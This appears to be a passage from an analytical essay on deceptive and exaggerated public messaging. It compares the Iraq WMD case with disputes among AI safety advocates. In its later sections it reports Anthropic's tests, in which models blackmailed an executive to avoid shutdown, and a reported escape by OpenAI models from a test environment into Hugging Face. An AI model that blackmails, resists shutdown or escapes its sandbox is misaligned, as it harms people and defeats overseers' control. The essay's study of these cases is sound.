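| Saddam was ready to give terrorists weapons to attack America | He was unwilling to attack America at that time | He "could provide one of his hidden weapons to terrorists" (Bush) | Contradicted by the intelligence |

On chemical and biological stocks, officials mostly repeated what the agencies had told them in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement like the old missile forecasts. The committee's 2004 report had blamed the agencies' error on "a collective presumption" that Iraq had the weapons (Arms Control Association, *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*). Analysts took ambiguous evidence as proof. The historian John Prados (2008, *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*)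 adds that analysts had received little new information since UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998. They knew that Saddam had deceived the inspectors and made the kind of sincere misreading that Jervis described, assuming that he was hiding weapons when he was concealing that he had none.

The agencies were also readier to believe evidence that the weapons existed than evidence that they did not. By Prados's account, they largely discounted Iraqi scientists who told the CIA that there were no weapons, but used exiles who said the opposite, despite the CIA's own misgivings about them. One defector, "Curveball", invented his claims about mobile germ factories. In 2004 the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements about the weapons, but Rockefeller objected that it had defined pressure too narrowly (PBS 2004). Cheney went to CIA headquarters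 almost a dozen times and sent his briefers back for more when he disliked an answer. An analyst could respond to that by writing fewer unwelcome reports, and still believe every report he wrote.

The nuclear claim had weaker support. Before 2002 the agencies agreed only that Iraq had "probably continued low-level theoretical R&D", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank. The main new physical evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" (Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal, *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth*, 2008). The Department of Energy thought they were probably for something else. White House officials later said that George Tenet, the CIA's director, had repeatedly assured them about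 the tubes. But Tenet said in a statement to The New York Times that he had "made it clear" that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological one.

Officials often implied more about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda than they stated. The committee accepted that the two had been in contact, but objected that officials had "left the impression that the contacts led to substantive Iraqi cooperation" (conclusions reproduced in Gertz (2008), *CNN, Fox News falsely suggested Senate report finding Bush administration "misled Americans"*). In September 2002, Cheney said he was not alleging Iraqi responsibility for the September 11 attacks, but then mentioned reports that the lead hijacker, Mohamed Atta, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The agencies never confirmed the meeting. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Powell thought it had not happened and refused to include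 it in his speech to the United Nations.

Bush warned that Saddam "could" arm terrorists but did not say how likely that was. The intelligence agencies had judged that Saddam was unwilling to attack the United States, partly because he feared giving it a stronger case for war. Most of their assessments suggested that he would become more dangerous if he expected an invasion. They also warned that his intentions were hard to read, and in the 2002 estimate they expressed low confidence about whether he might share weapons with al-Qaeda if desperate. Officials could have sincerely feared that he would arm terrorists, but it would have been dishonest to say that the intelligence showed this was likely.

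### Certainty as a claim of its own

Officials also claimed that the evidence left little room for doubt. The Carnegie Endowment found that they sounded much more alarmed and more certain from the middle of 2002, apparently without new, concrete intelligence to justify the change. According to The New Republic's *The First Casualty*, Tenet had warned of a nuclear threat from North Korea in his January 2002 review of weapons proliferation but had not mentioned one from Iraq.

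The CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons in October 2002, and officials presented it as a public version of the secret estimate. The Carnegie Endowment compared the two and found that the public version omitted dissents by the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau. It used phrases such as "most analysts believe" where whole agencies had disagreed. It also left out a box showing how confident the agencies were in each judgement. Prados found that the CIA had drafted much of the white paper by July, before Congress asked for the estimate, and that every later change strengthened the charges against Iraq.

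Few people could correct the omissions. As Rockefeller complained, the executive branch could declassify whatever helped its case, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution. Listeners can discount spin if they know what the speaker has left out, but in this case the omitted intelligence was classified.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told a House committee in 2002 that many of Iraq's weapons facilities were "underground and deeply buried". In the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, Senator Ron Wyden responded that no agency claimed to know where such facilities were or to be certain that they existed. He thought Rumsfeld wanted to show that airstrikes would not be enough. Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators, although the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned of serious resistance. Officials made Saddam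 look more dangerous and the war look easier than the intelligence did, and both errors favoured invading.

Between November 2002 and February 2003, UN inspectors made more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites and reported no evidence of active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. According to Crail's sources, neither the agencies nor the administration reassessed the October estimate. An official convinced that Saddam was hiding his weapons would have expected inspectors to find little, so ignoring their findings does not prove bad faith. But the findings should still have made that official somewhat less sure, unless he thought inspectors had no chance of finding the weapons.

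### The Republican objections

The committee approved the report by ten votes to five. Two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, endorsed it, although they said they would have supported some of the amendments that never came to a vote. Four others, led by Christopher Bond, signed a dissent. They complained that the majority had "cherry-picked information and distorted policymakers' statements", had given the officials no chance to respond and had refused to examine what Democrats had said.

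Democrats had indeed said similar things. Rockefeller himself spoke in 2002 of "unmistakable evidence" that Saddam was working aggressively to develop nuclear weapons. This supports the view that an honest person could have believed in the weapons, since Rockefeller was not the one selling the war. It is less useful as independent confirmation, because the Democrats relied on the same agencies and, according to Rockefeller, members of Congress did not see the raw intelligence. It also does not excuse the administration's more specific claims. A stronger objection to using the report to show that the officials lied is that they did not get a hearing, where they might have explained what they knew. In the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, a senior committee aide called it "inherently problematic" to try to "climb inside the heads" of policymakers.

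The conservative blog Power Line argued that officials had no duty to publicise the dissents, because they believed the majority of the agencies and thought the minority was wrong. It also pointed out that some officials had made their statements before the estimate set out the dissents. The committee had found, however, that the disagreement among the agencies predated the estimate. The defence also works only for an official who says what he believes. An official who says the government *knows* something "with absolute certainty" is also describing the evidence, and that description is false if the government's own experts seriously disagree.

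The committee's verdict differed by claim, so both sides could quote it. In his Washington Post column *Report complicates 'Bush Lied' mantra*, Hiatt stressed the claims the committee had found substantiated. The American Conservative called his reading misleading.

### Fear, pretext and the same few documents

Scholars have gone further than the committee and asked what Bush and his advisers believed. Jervis saw "little reason to doubt" that they sincerely thought Saddam had active weapons programmes. Almost everyone thought so, including analysts in countries that opposed the war, and Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years. The historian Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the officials, argues that the September 11 attacks left them angry, frightened and worried that they would fail to stop the next one. A danger they had once accepted now seemed intolerable. On this account, they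 exaggerated some details but did not invent the threat.

The political scientist Ahsan Butt thinks the weapons were a pretext for the war. He argues that the September 11 attacks had damaged America's reputation for unchallengeable power, and that the administration wanted to restore it by crushing a weak and unpopular enemy. He quotes Rumsfeld saying on the day of the attacks that the country needed to bomb somewhere besides Afghanistan to prove that it was "big and strong". Tenet wrote in his memoir that he doubted the weapons were even the principal cause of the war, though he had a motive to say so because it made his agency's mistakes matter less.

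These scholars work from a small fraction of the records, and sometimes interpret the same document differently. On 11 October 2001 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Bush that he had "no doubt we need to deal with Saddam", but that they could devise a strategy for later. Leffler thinks the letter shows two leaders in no hurry who wanted to press Iraq to disarm, while Butt thinks they had already agreed to remove Saddam and were only discussing when.

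The two camps disagree largely because they treat testimony differently. Leffler and Jervis broadly trust what officials say about their motives. Butt and others who see the war as a bid for dominance do not, and give more weight to what the same people had argued for in the 1990s. Historians who trust officials may repeat the self-serving parts of their memoirs, while those who distrust them can treat every expression of fear as part of the cover story, so an official who really was afraid has no way to show it. New documents may not settle the matter, because Britain has since released a great many and the two camps still read them differently.

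Each camp also struggles with a question the other answers easily. Those who think weapons and terrorism were the motive cannot easily explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear programme, or Iran, which sponsored more terrorism. The dominance camp has trouble explaining why the invasion came only after September 2001.

Butt's argument is also compatible with much of Jervis's. An official could believe that Saddam had chemical weapons and still want war for another reason. He would be sincere about the weapons but would mislead the public about why he wanted to invade.

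Kaufmann judged the administration's claims against the evidence, without relying on motives, and found systematic inflation. In his view, information that undercut the main claims was available before the invasion, but public debate failed to correct them because the White House controlled the intelligence and had unusual authority on foreign policy, and because the press and the opposition were poor checks on it after September 11. The Senate committee's findings fit this account best on al-Qaeda and least well on chemical and biological stocks, where the government's own experts shared the error.

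Mearsheimer makes the narrowest charge, that officials lied when they said they knew *for certain* that Iraq had the weapons, because they knew or suspected that their claim of certainty was untrue. He inferred this from the gap between their public statements and the doubts in the intelligence, but they may still have sincerely felt certain. The British drafting records are better evidence of intent.

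### How the British dossier came to be about Iraq

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, and Parliament returned from recess to hear Blair present it. Blair and his communications chief, Alastair Campbell, have always maintained that its purpose was to inform a public that wanted to know what the intelligence showed. Herring and Robinson reconstructed the dossier's history from released emails, minutes and drafts, and found that it had a different purpose.

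In February 2002 officials planned a paper on four countries with worrying weapons programmes: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya. One official observed that Iraq "continues to look a bit thin". On 11 March the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, asked for Iraq to come first and have more text, because the paper had to show an exceptional threat from Iraq and did not yet do so. Four days later John Scarlett suggested covering only Iraq. Scarlett chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the prime minister. He wrote that one advantage would be "obscuring the fact that in terms of WMD, Iraq is not that exceptional". The paper soon covered only Iraq.

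Few such records come closer to a confession than Scarlett's minute. In it, he stated a fact that would weaken the case and recommended a change because it would hide that fact. He was proposing to deceive by omission, which a mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons cannot explain.

On the same day, Tim Dowse, a Foreign Office official, suggested a way to disguise a fall in the estimate of Iraq's chemical ingredients. The government could stop giving the amount in tonnes and instead say how many warheads or bombs the chemicals could fill. He admitted that experts could convert the figures back, though laymen could not. Nobody used the idea. Two days later, Blair wrote that the weapons problem did not seem "obviously worse than 3 years ago" and that "we have to re-order our story and message".

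The government shelved the paper in late March. Major General Michael Laurie, who helped gather intelligence for it, later said that the four-country version "did not make a case for war" and that his staff had to look for more. In early September, a Foreign Office press chief was still complaining about the lack of a "killer fact". On 11 September, an official told the agencies that Blair's office wanted the document "as strong as possible within the bounds of the available intelligence". A Cabinet Office official advised Scarlett to weigh each caveat against how opponents of war would use it.

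Some of the records support the opposite view. Campbell told Scarlett that the dossier should contain nothing that the intelligence agencies were not "100% happy with". The instruction to stay within the bounds of the intelligence also formally limited what the dossier could claim. The academic James Humphreys regards the dossier as ordinary spin in the service of a legitimate aim, but that defence is weaker because the final text went beyond the limit.

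### Report X

On 11 September MI6, the foreign intelligence service, received a report from a new, untested source. The analyst Brian Jones later named it Report X. Its contents are still secret, but it apparently claimed, with little or no proof, that Iraq had sped up production of chemical and biological agents. The source promised to supply the proof within weeks. One MI6 officer called him "a chap who promised the crock of gold at the end of the rainbow". The head of MI6, Sir Richard Dearlove, briefed Blair on the report the next day and told him the source was unproven.

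The dossier changed within days. Intelligence officials use "indicates" for a weaker finding than "judge", and the drafts moved from one to the other.

| Date in 2002 | Document | Readers | Wording on production of chemical and biological agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Committee assessment | Government | Intelligence "indicates" that it is taking place |
| 10–11 September | Dossier draft | Public | Some stocks are "probably" from recent production |
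| 16 September | Dossier draft | Public | Intelligence "allows us to judge" that it has continued |
| 24 September | Blair's foreword | Public | Established "beyond doubt" |
| 28 October | Committee assessment | Government | Intelligence "indicates" it |

The last row matters most because it shows that the experts were still telling ministers "indicates" a month after they had told the public something stronger. If Report X had convinced them, they should have strengthened their advice to ministers too. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories also hardened from "indicates" to "judge", although no new intelligence about them had arrived.

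Report X also helped to silence objections to the dossier's most famous claim, that Iraq could launch chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff protested that the wording was too strong, but a senior colleague overruled them by citing this new intelligence, which was too sensitive for them to see. Campbell, who was not an intelligence officer, had heard about the report from Dearlove.

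The failure to find weapons in 2003 proves that the dossier was wrong, but not that it was deliberately exaggerated. Most of the world's intelligence agencies were wrong too, and no weapons would have been found even if every sentence had been an honest summary. The drafts are better evidence of exaggeration. The same small group had the same intelligence throughout, apart from one untested report, known as Report X, so changes in the wording need some other explanation. Herring and Robinson conclude that the people in charge knew Report X was untested and deliberately used it to claim more than they could support. Those people may have sincerely hoped that the source would provide the missing evidence, in which case, as Herring and Robinson put it, they "gambled that deception would become vindication".

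### The inquiries and Blair's foreword

Four British inquiries had examined the dossier by 2004, and all rejected deliberate deception as the main explanation. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found that the claims were probably well founded on the intelligence then available. The Intelligence and Security Committee said that the dossier should have reported the uncertainty, but found no political pressure on the assessors. Lord Hutton found that it contained nothing its authors knew or believed to be false. Lord Butler was more critical, calling it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not include the warnings about thin intelligence.

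Butler also contradicted himself. He wrote that the dossier's judgements went to, "although not beyond", the outer limits of the intelligence, but he also wrote that Report X had led to a stronger assessment of chemical weapons production than the intelligence justified.

The fifth inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016. It found that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was producing weapons. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, a less critical finding than Herring and Robinson's. He also examined the new source, whose second report had described chemical agents in glass containers. Someone pointed out that this resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*. By February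 2003 MI6 had concluded that the source was lying, but it did not tell Blair's office. Blair should have been told before he went to war, though he had known in September that the source was unproven.

In the foreword, Blair wrote that he *believed* the intelligence had established continued production "beyond doubt". Chilcot thought that by resting the claim on what Blair believed, the foreword distinguished his beliefs from the judgements the intelligence committee had actually reached. Herring and Robinson could not decide whether Blair was lying or had deceived himself about what Report X would bring.

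### Believing the weapons, overstating the proof

In a 2007 speech, Butler said that Blair sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons but was "disingenuous" about the fact that the intelligence did not prove it. Someone who gives such a warning can be honest about the danger and dishonest about the evidence for it.

Suppose a prime minister is 90 percent sure that Iraq is making chemical weapons, mostly because of Saddam's record. He knows that the intelligence alone would justify only 60 percent confidence. He announces that the intelligence has settled the matter, and his listeners conclude that it justifies 95 percent. They are now only 5 points more confident than he is that Iraq is making the weapons, but they overestimate the strength of the intelligence by 35 points. That overestimate can change a vote, because a member of parliament who distrusts the prime minister's hunches would have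 discounted his personal confidence but has no such reason to discount the intelligence services' findings. If she had known that the intelligence justified only 60 percent, she might have asked for a few more months of inspections.

Jervis and Mearsheimer can therefore both be right, because Jervis is writing about the belief that the weapons existed and Mearsheimer about claims to be certain of it. Scott McClellan, Bush's former press secretary, gave a similar account. He did not believe that Bush or his staff had "deliberately or consciously sought to deceive", yet he accused them of "shading the truth" and of intentionally ignoring contrary intelligence. McClellan evidently reserved "deceive" for outright lies. By the definitions of omission and distortion used here, shading the truth to win support is also deception, even when the person doing it is convinced the danger is real.

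Sincere belief probably makes this kind of deception easier. An official who is sure the weapons exist can regard a missing caveat as a technicality that will soon be irrelevant. If Report X's source had delivered the promised intelligence, Blair would have been right about the weapons, but the dossier would still have misled Parliament about what the government knew on 24 September 2002.

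## The dispute among AI safety advocates over alarming and simplified messages

AI safety advocates argue publicly about how alarming their messages should be. Some want to say plainly that AI may kill everyone, while others prefer to begin with dangers that officials find easier to accept, such as bioweapons. Some insist that every claim should match the evidence, while a few accept exaggeration as necessary for a successful movement. Because the advocates give their reasons openly, it is easier to compare their messages with their beliefs than it was to compare the Iraq dossier with the beliefs of the officials who wrote it.

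### Speaking bluntly about extinction

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He says listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so people who treat their fear of extinction as shameful teach others to dismiss it. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The most they would say was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was a superintelligence wiping out humanity, which could start in as little as three years.

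Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules with real force. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped write it concluded that his advice had been wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He thought that asking for annual reports to stop everyone from dying looked "fishy". National politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were also describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, which suggested to him that they had never understood the fear behind it.

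Soares admits that the veto didn't support either view over the other, because he and his friend each had an explanation for it. In a later exchange he recalled thinking that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he warned that this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend were partly judging the bill by different goals.

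Soares's better evidence is the response to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but noted that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some influential people will publicly praise a blunt warning, but not that they would vote for what Soares and Yudkowsky want.

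### Leading with a more acceptable danger

Advocates who prefer to start with bioweapons or other familiar harms reasonably argue that an official who hears about killer superintelligence first may stop listening, while one who accepts a smaller danger may later consider the larger one. Some also argue that the same safeguards would help with both. Critics reply that milder dangers often have milder remedies. For example, a company worried about a misbehaving recommendation system could keep a simpler one ready as a replacement, but this would do little against an AI that could resist shutdown.

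This approach can also mislead people by understating the threat. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will escape human control and kill everyone, and a 2 percent chance that it will help terrorists cause a pandemic. She talks to a senator only about pandemics because she wants to sound normal, and he leaves thinking that the worst risk from AI is about 2 percent. She has deceived him by omission, and she would be lying if he asked what worried her most and she said pandemics.

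Soares gives similar examples, including an advocate who privately thinks the danger is substantial but says it is worth attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". His test is whether the speaker has plainly named the key issue, which he distinguishes from causing as much concern as possible. The test depends on what the speaker believes, so someone whose greatest fear is bioweapons can honestly lead with them.

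Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend campaigning on jobs and children to make AI a political priority and create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. They consider existential risk well supported, but think that most people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to an unprecedented danger. They also recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", after explaining that such stories lead people to overestimate how common the harm is. Every story in such a campaign could be true, but the campaign could still understate the danger its organisers fear most and exaggerate a smaller one.

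### Calling Meta's models "unsafe"

The argument for careful wording came up in September 2023, when the campaigner Holly Elmore announced a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), so anyone could download a model and remove its safety measures. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) wrote that "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe."

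Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, objected in the comments that the current models were far less dangerous than those most safety advocates feared. He wanted the protest to target Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might do. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of how people could use them, and that later releases would be even less safe. Ngo replied that using one word for both dangers made advocates look like "miscalibrated alarmists". He called it a motte and bailey, the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He feared that in five or ten years, earlier claims that had turned out false would hurt the credibility of proposals to prevent extinction.

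Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that the public would notice the distinction. He thought most people would hear either version as "this company's AI work is bad", and that this was enough to create pressure. He thought precision mattered more when drafting laws. He also wanted to build coalitions with people worried about present harms. Another commenter saw this as hiding behind moderate dangers and feared it would lead to rules that did nothing about extinction.

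Johnston defended imprecision, and a commenter called simeon_c went further and defended being wrong in a useful direction. He thought no social movement had ever been well calibrated, and guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement even though it left large parts of European society with mistaken beliefs. He thought this would be acceptable as long as a moderate faction and serious debate also existed.

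His guess has the same weakness as studying only the scares that caught on. Successful movements may have exaggerated, but so may failed ones that nobody remembers, and he offered no comparison between them. His defence also differs from Elmore's. She said she believed the models were unsafe in both senses, so her sentence wasn't deliberate exaggeration as defined here, although she could have foreseen that some readers would take it to mean more than she meant. A campaigner who followed simeon_c's reasoning would knowingly spread a message that overstated the danger.

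Elmore removed the announcement's complaint that Llama was not truly open source after several commenters pointed out that the protesters wanted Meta to be less open. She kept the word "unsafe". Some people planned to attend even though they disagreed that the models were unsafe, including Matthew Barnett, who didn't think the Llama models were dangerous but feared that a later one would help terrorists.

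### The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. "It" is artificial superintelligence, and they write in the book that they do not intend the claim as hyperbole. Yudkowsky has elsewhere put humanity's chance of survival at zero. Their warning therefore closely matches what they believe, whether or not the evidence supports it.

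The title does leave out a condition. In the book, they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. A reader who sees only the cover might think they consider the problem unsolvable in principle. The title also describes only what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so a person could accept it and still expect humanity to survive by deciding not to build it.

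The book's title would be an exaggeration if many of the book's allies repeated it. One commenter on Soares's post agreed that people should state their concerns without shame but did not believe the title, and suggested saying that there is "a real threat model for existential risk". Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and repeats the title as a slogan overstates that belief by about 75 percentage points. Soares himself asks people to say what they think and not to claim his certainty.

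Trippenbach and colleagues criticise the title for a different reason. They expect it to attract attention but then make people defensive by reminding them of death. This prediction concerns whether the message works and is not evidence about whether the authors are honest.

### The year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman. In one of its endings, they kill nearly everyone. Many readers took the title as the authors' forecast, but the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median estimate to 2028, meaning he thought there was a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI by then. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031.

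AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI roughly as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
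| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts later moved back toward the year in the title. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an earlier milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

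The authors defend the title by distinguishing the median from the mode, which is the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, and 19 percent in 2028, and spreads the remaining 49 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 32 percent. Someone who takes "2027" to mean that the forecaster expects AGI by then will be too alarmed, even though 2027 is the most likely year in the forecast.

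The AI 2027 team disclosed the difference at launch. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* raised the question of whether they really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". It explained that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that nearly all the team saw the scenario's date as one of the most likely years. He also said that specific details make a scenario more useful to think about but less likely to come true. Readers may instead find a detailed scenario more likely, because people tend to judge vivid events as more probable.

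These disclosures are evidence against deliberate exaggeration, but the title "AI 2027" was still easy to misread. In early 2026, Inc. magazine published the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Kokotajlo had not been confident of any year, and even in the scenario AI does not turn on humanity until about 2030. AI Futures Project also complained that journalists compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. It accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed the old medians prominently, and it added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

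### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In the third case, the message was a test result. For its June 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave AI models control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the version that produced the best-known figures, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent.

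The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few ways to protect its goal except blackmail. They said so in the report, and added that they had seen no such behaviour in real use. They also acknowledged that placing the affair so conveniently among the emails might have prompted the models to use it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of trials when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 7 percent when it wrote that it thought it was being tested. This could mean that tests understate the danger, although what a model writes about its situation may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

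The 96 percent figure is a rate within one contrived situation, and it doesn't measure how often such situations arise. Headlines tended to leave out the contrived setup. After Anthropic described an earlier version of the test in May 2025, the BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Anyone who repeats the percentage without describing the setup makes the same omission.

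*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research more broadly. It compared studies of AI "scheming" to 1970s experiments that tried to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and read too much human intention into the animals' behaviour. Anthropic's reason for building an extreme test was that developers need to find failures before they happen in real use. That is a good reason to run the test, even if the critics are right about how people interpret the results.

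Describing AI in human terms may affect readers less than critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles about AI in two versions, one of which used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do". The version made little or no difference to readers' opinions about AI. This finding may not extend to warnings that use words like "blackmail", because the articles were neutral explainers and "blackmail" describes an act as well as a state of mind.

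### The charge of crying wolf

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. The charge is strongest against the few warnings that named both a harm and a date.

| Warning | What it predicted | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, around 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010, probably causing extinction | Failed |
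| OpenAI, February 2019 | People might use its text generator GPT-2 for fake news and spam | OpenAI released it in full that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | No dated catastrophe; it asked for a six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 | No pause, and no forecast to check |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Due between 2028 and 2043 |
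| Elmore, September 2023 | Meta's released models are "fundamentally unsafe" | No catastrophe, but she had given no measure of "unsafe" |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Even odds of AGI by 2028 | Not yet due |

Yudkowsky's prediction is the clearest failure. He was about 20 and writing about a different technology, but it shows that he has been wrong about extinction before. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned ordinary misuse, though people often cite it as if the company had feared the end of the world.

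Critics also count calls for regulation as failed predictions. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, a level that publicly available models had already passed. The threshold looks too low in hindsight. But a sensible precaution against an unlikely disaster will usually turn out to be unnecessary, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the proposal was a mistake.

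Advocates can't rely on that defence forever. If a campaigner says that catastrophe could come at any time and never gives a date, no number of safe years can count against the warning. Some advocates accept that the charge will be fair if AI able to overpower humanity has not appeared by about 2035. Others were already worried in 2023 that the public would tire of the subject by 2028, just as the real danger approached. Ngo's complaint about "unsafe" was an argument of this kind. Nobody has yet measured whether earlier warnings have reduced trust in advocates.

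### What the messages do to audiences

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

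The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was on the edge of statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate both highly without choosing between them. The experiments therefore can't show whether extinction warnings affect how a government divides a limited budget.

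Longer warnings can also change opinions. Hou and colleagues had 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about humans losing control of AI showed no clear change, even though the articles were about such dangers. In a pilot test by Noah C. Wilson, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. People who have just read a warning may report more concern partly because they think the researcher expects it.

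Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience when Soares presented his book at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist, for about 35. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Those who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

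The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The result is still relevant to whether he was honest. Soares thinks catastrophe is nearly certain on that path, so his talk moved listeners closer to his own view and left most of them well short of it. The talk therefore followed the rule against predictably moving listeners away from the speaker's own estimate. Someone who privately put the risk at 10 percent would have broken that rule by giving the same talk, because this audience already thought the risk was much higher.

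In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest overall. This method only compares messages with one another, so it can't show that the existential risk messages had no effect. A message can also change beliefs without making anyone act. The study doesn't settle the argument between Ngo and simeon_c, because it didn't test an exaggerated warning against an accurate version of the same warning.

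Real events may persuade people more than predictions do. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Catastrophe then seemed plausible to many people who had thought it far-fetched.

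The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time and gave no sample sizes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The story also needs to include the evaluator METR's finding that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That is alarming for a different reason than an attempt to harm people would be. But support for the campaigners' policies may not depend on the story. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

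## Whether AI company leaders believe their own warnings

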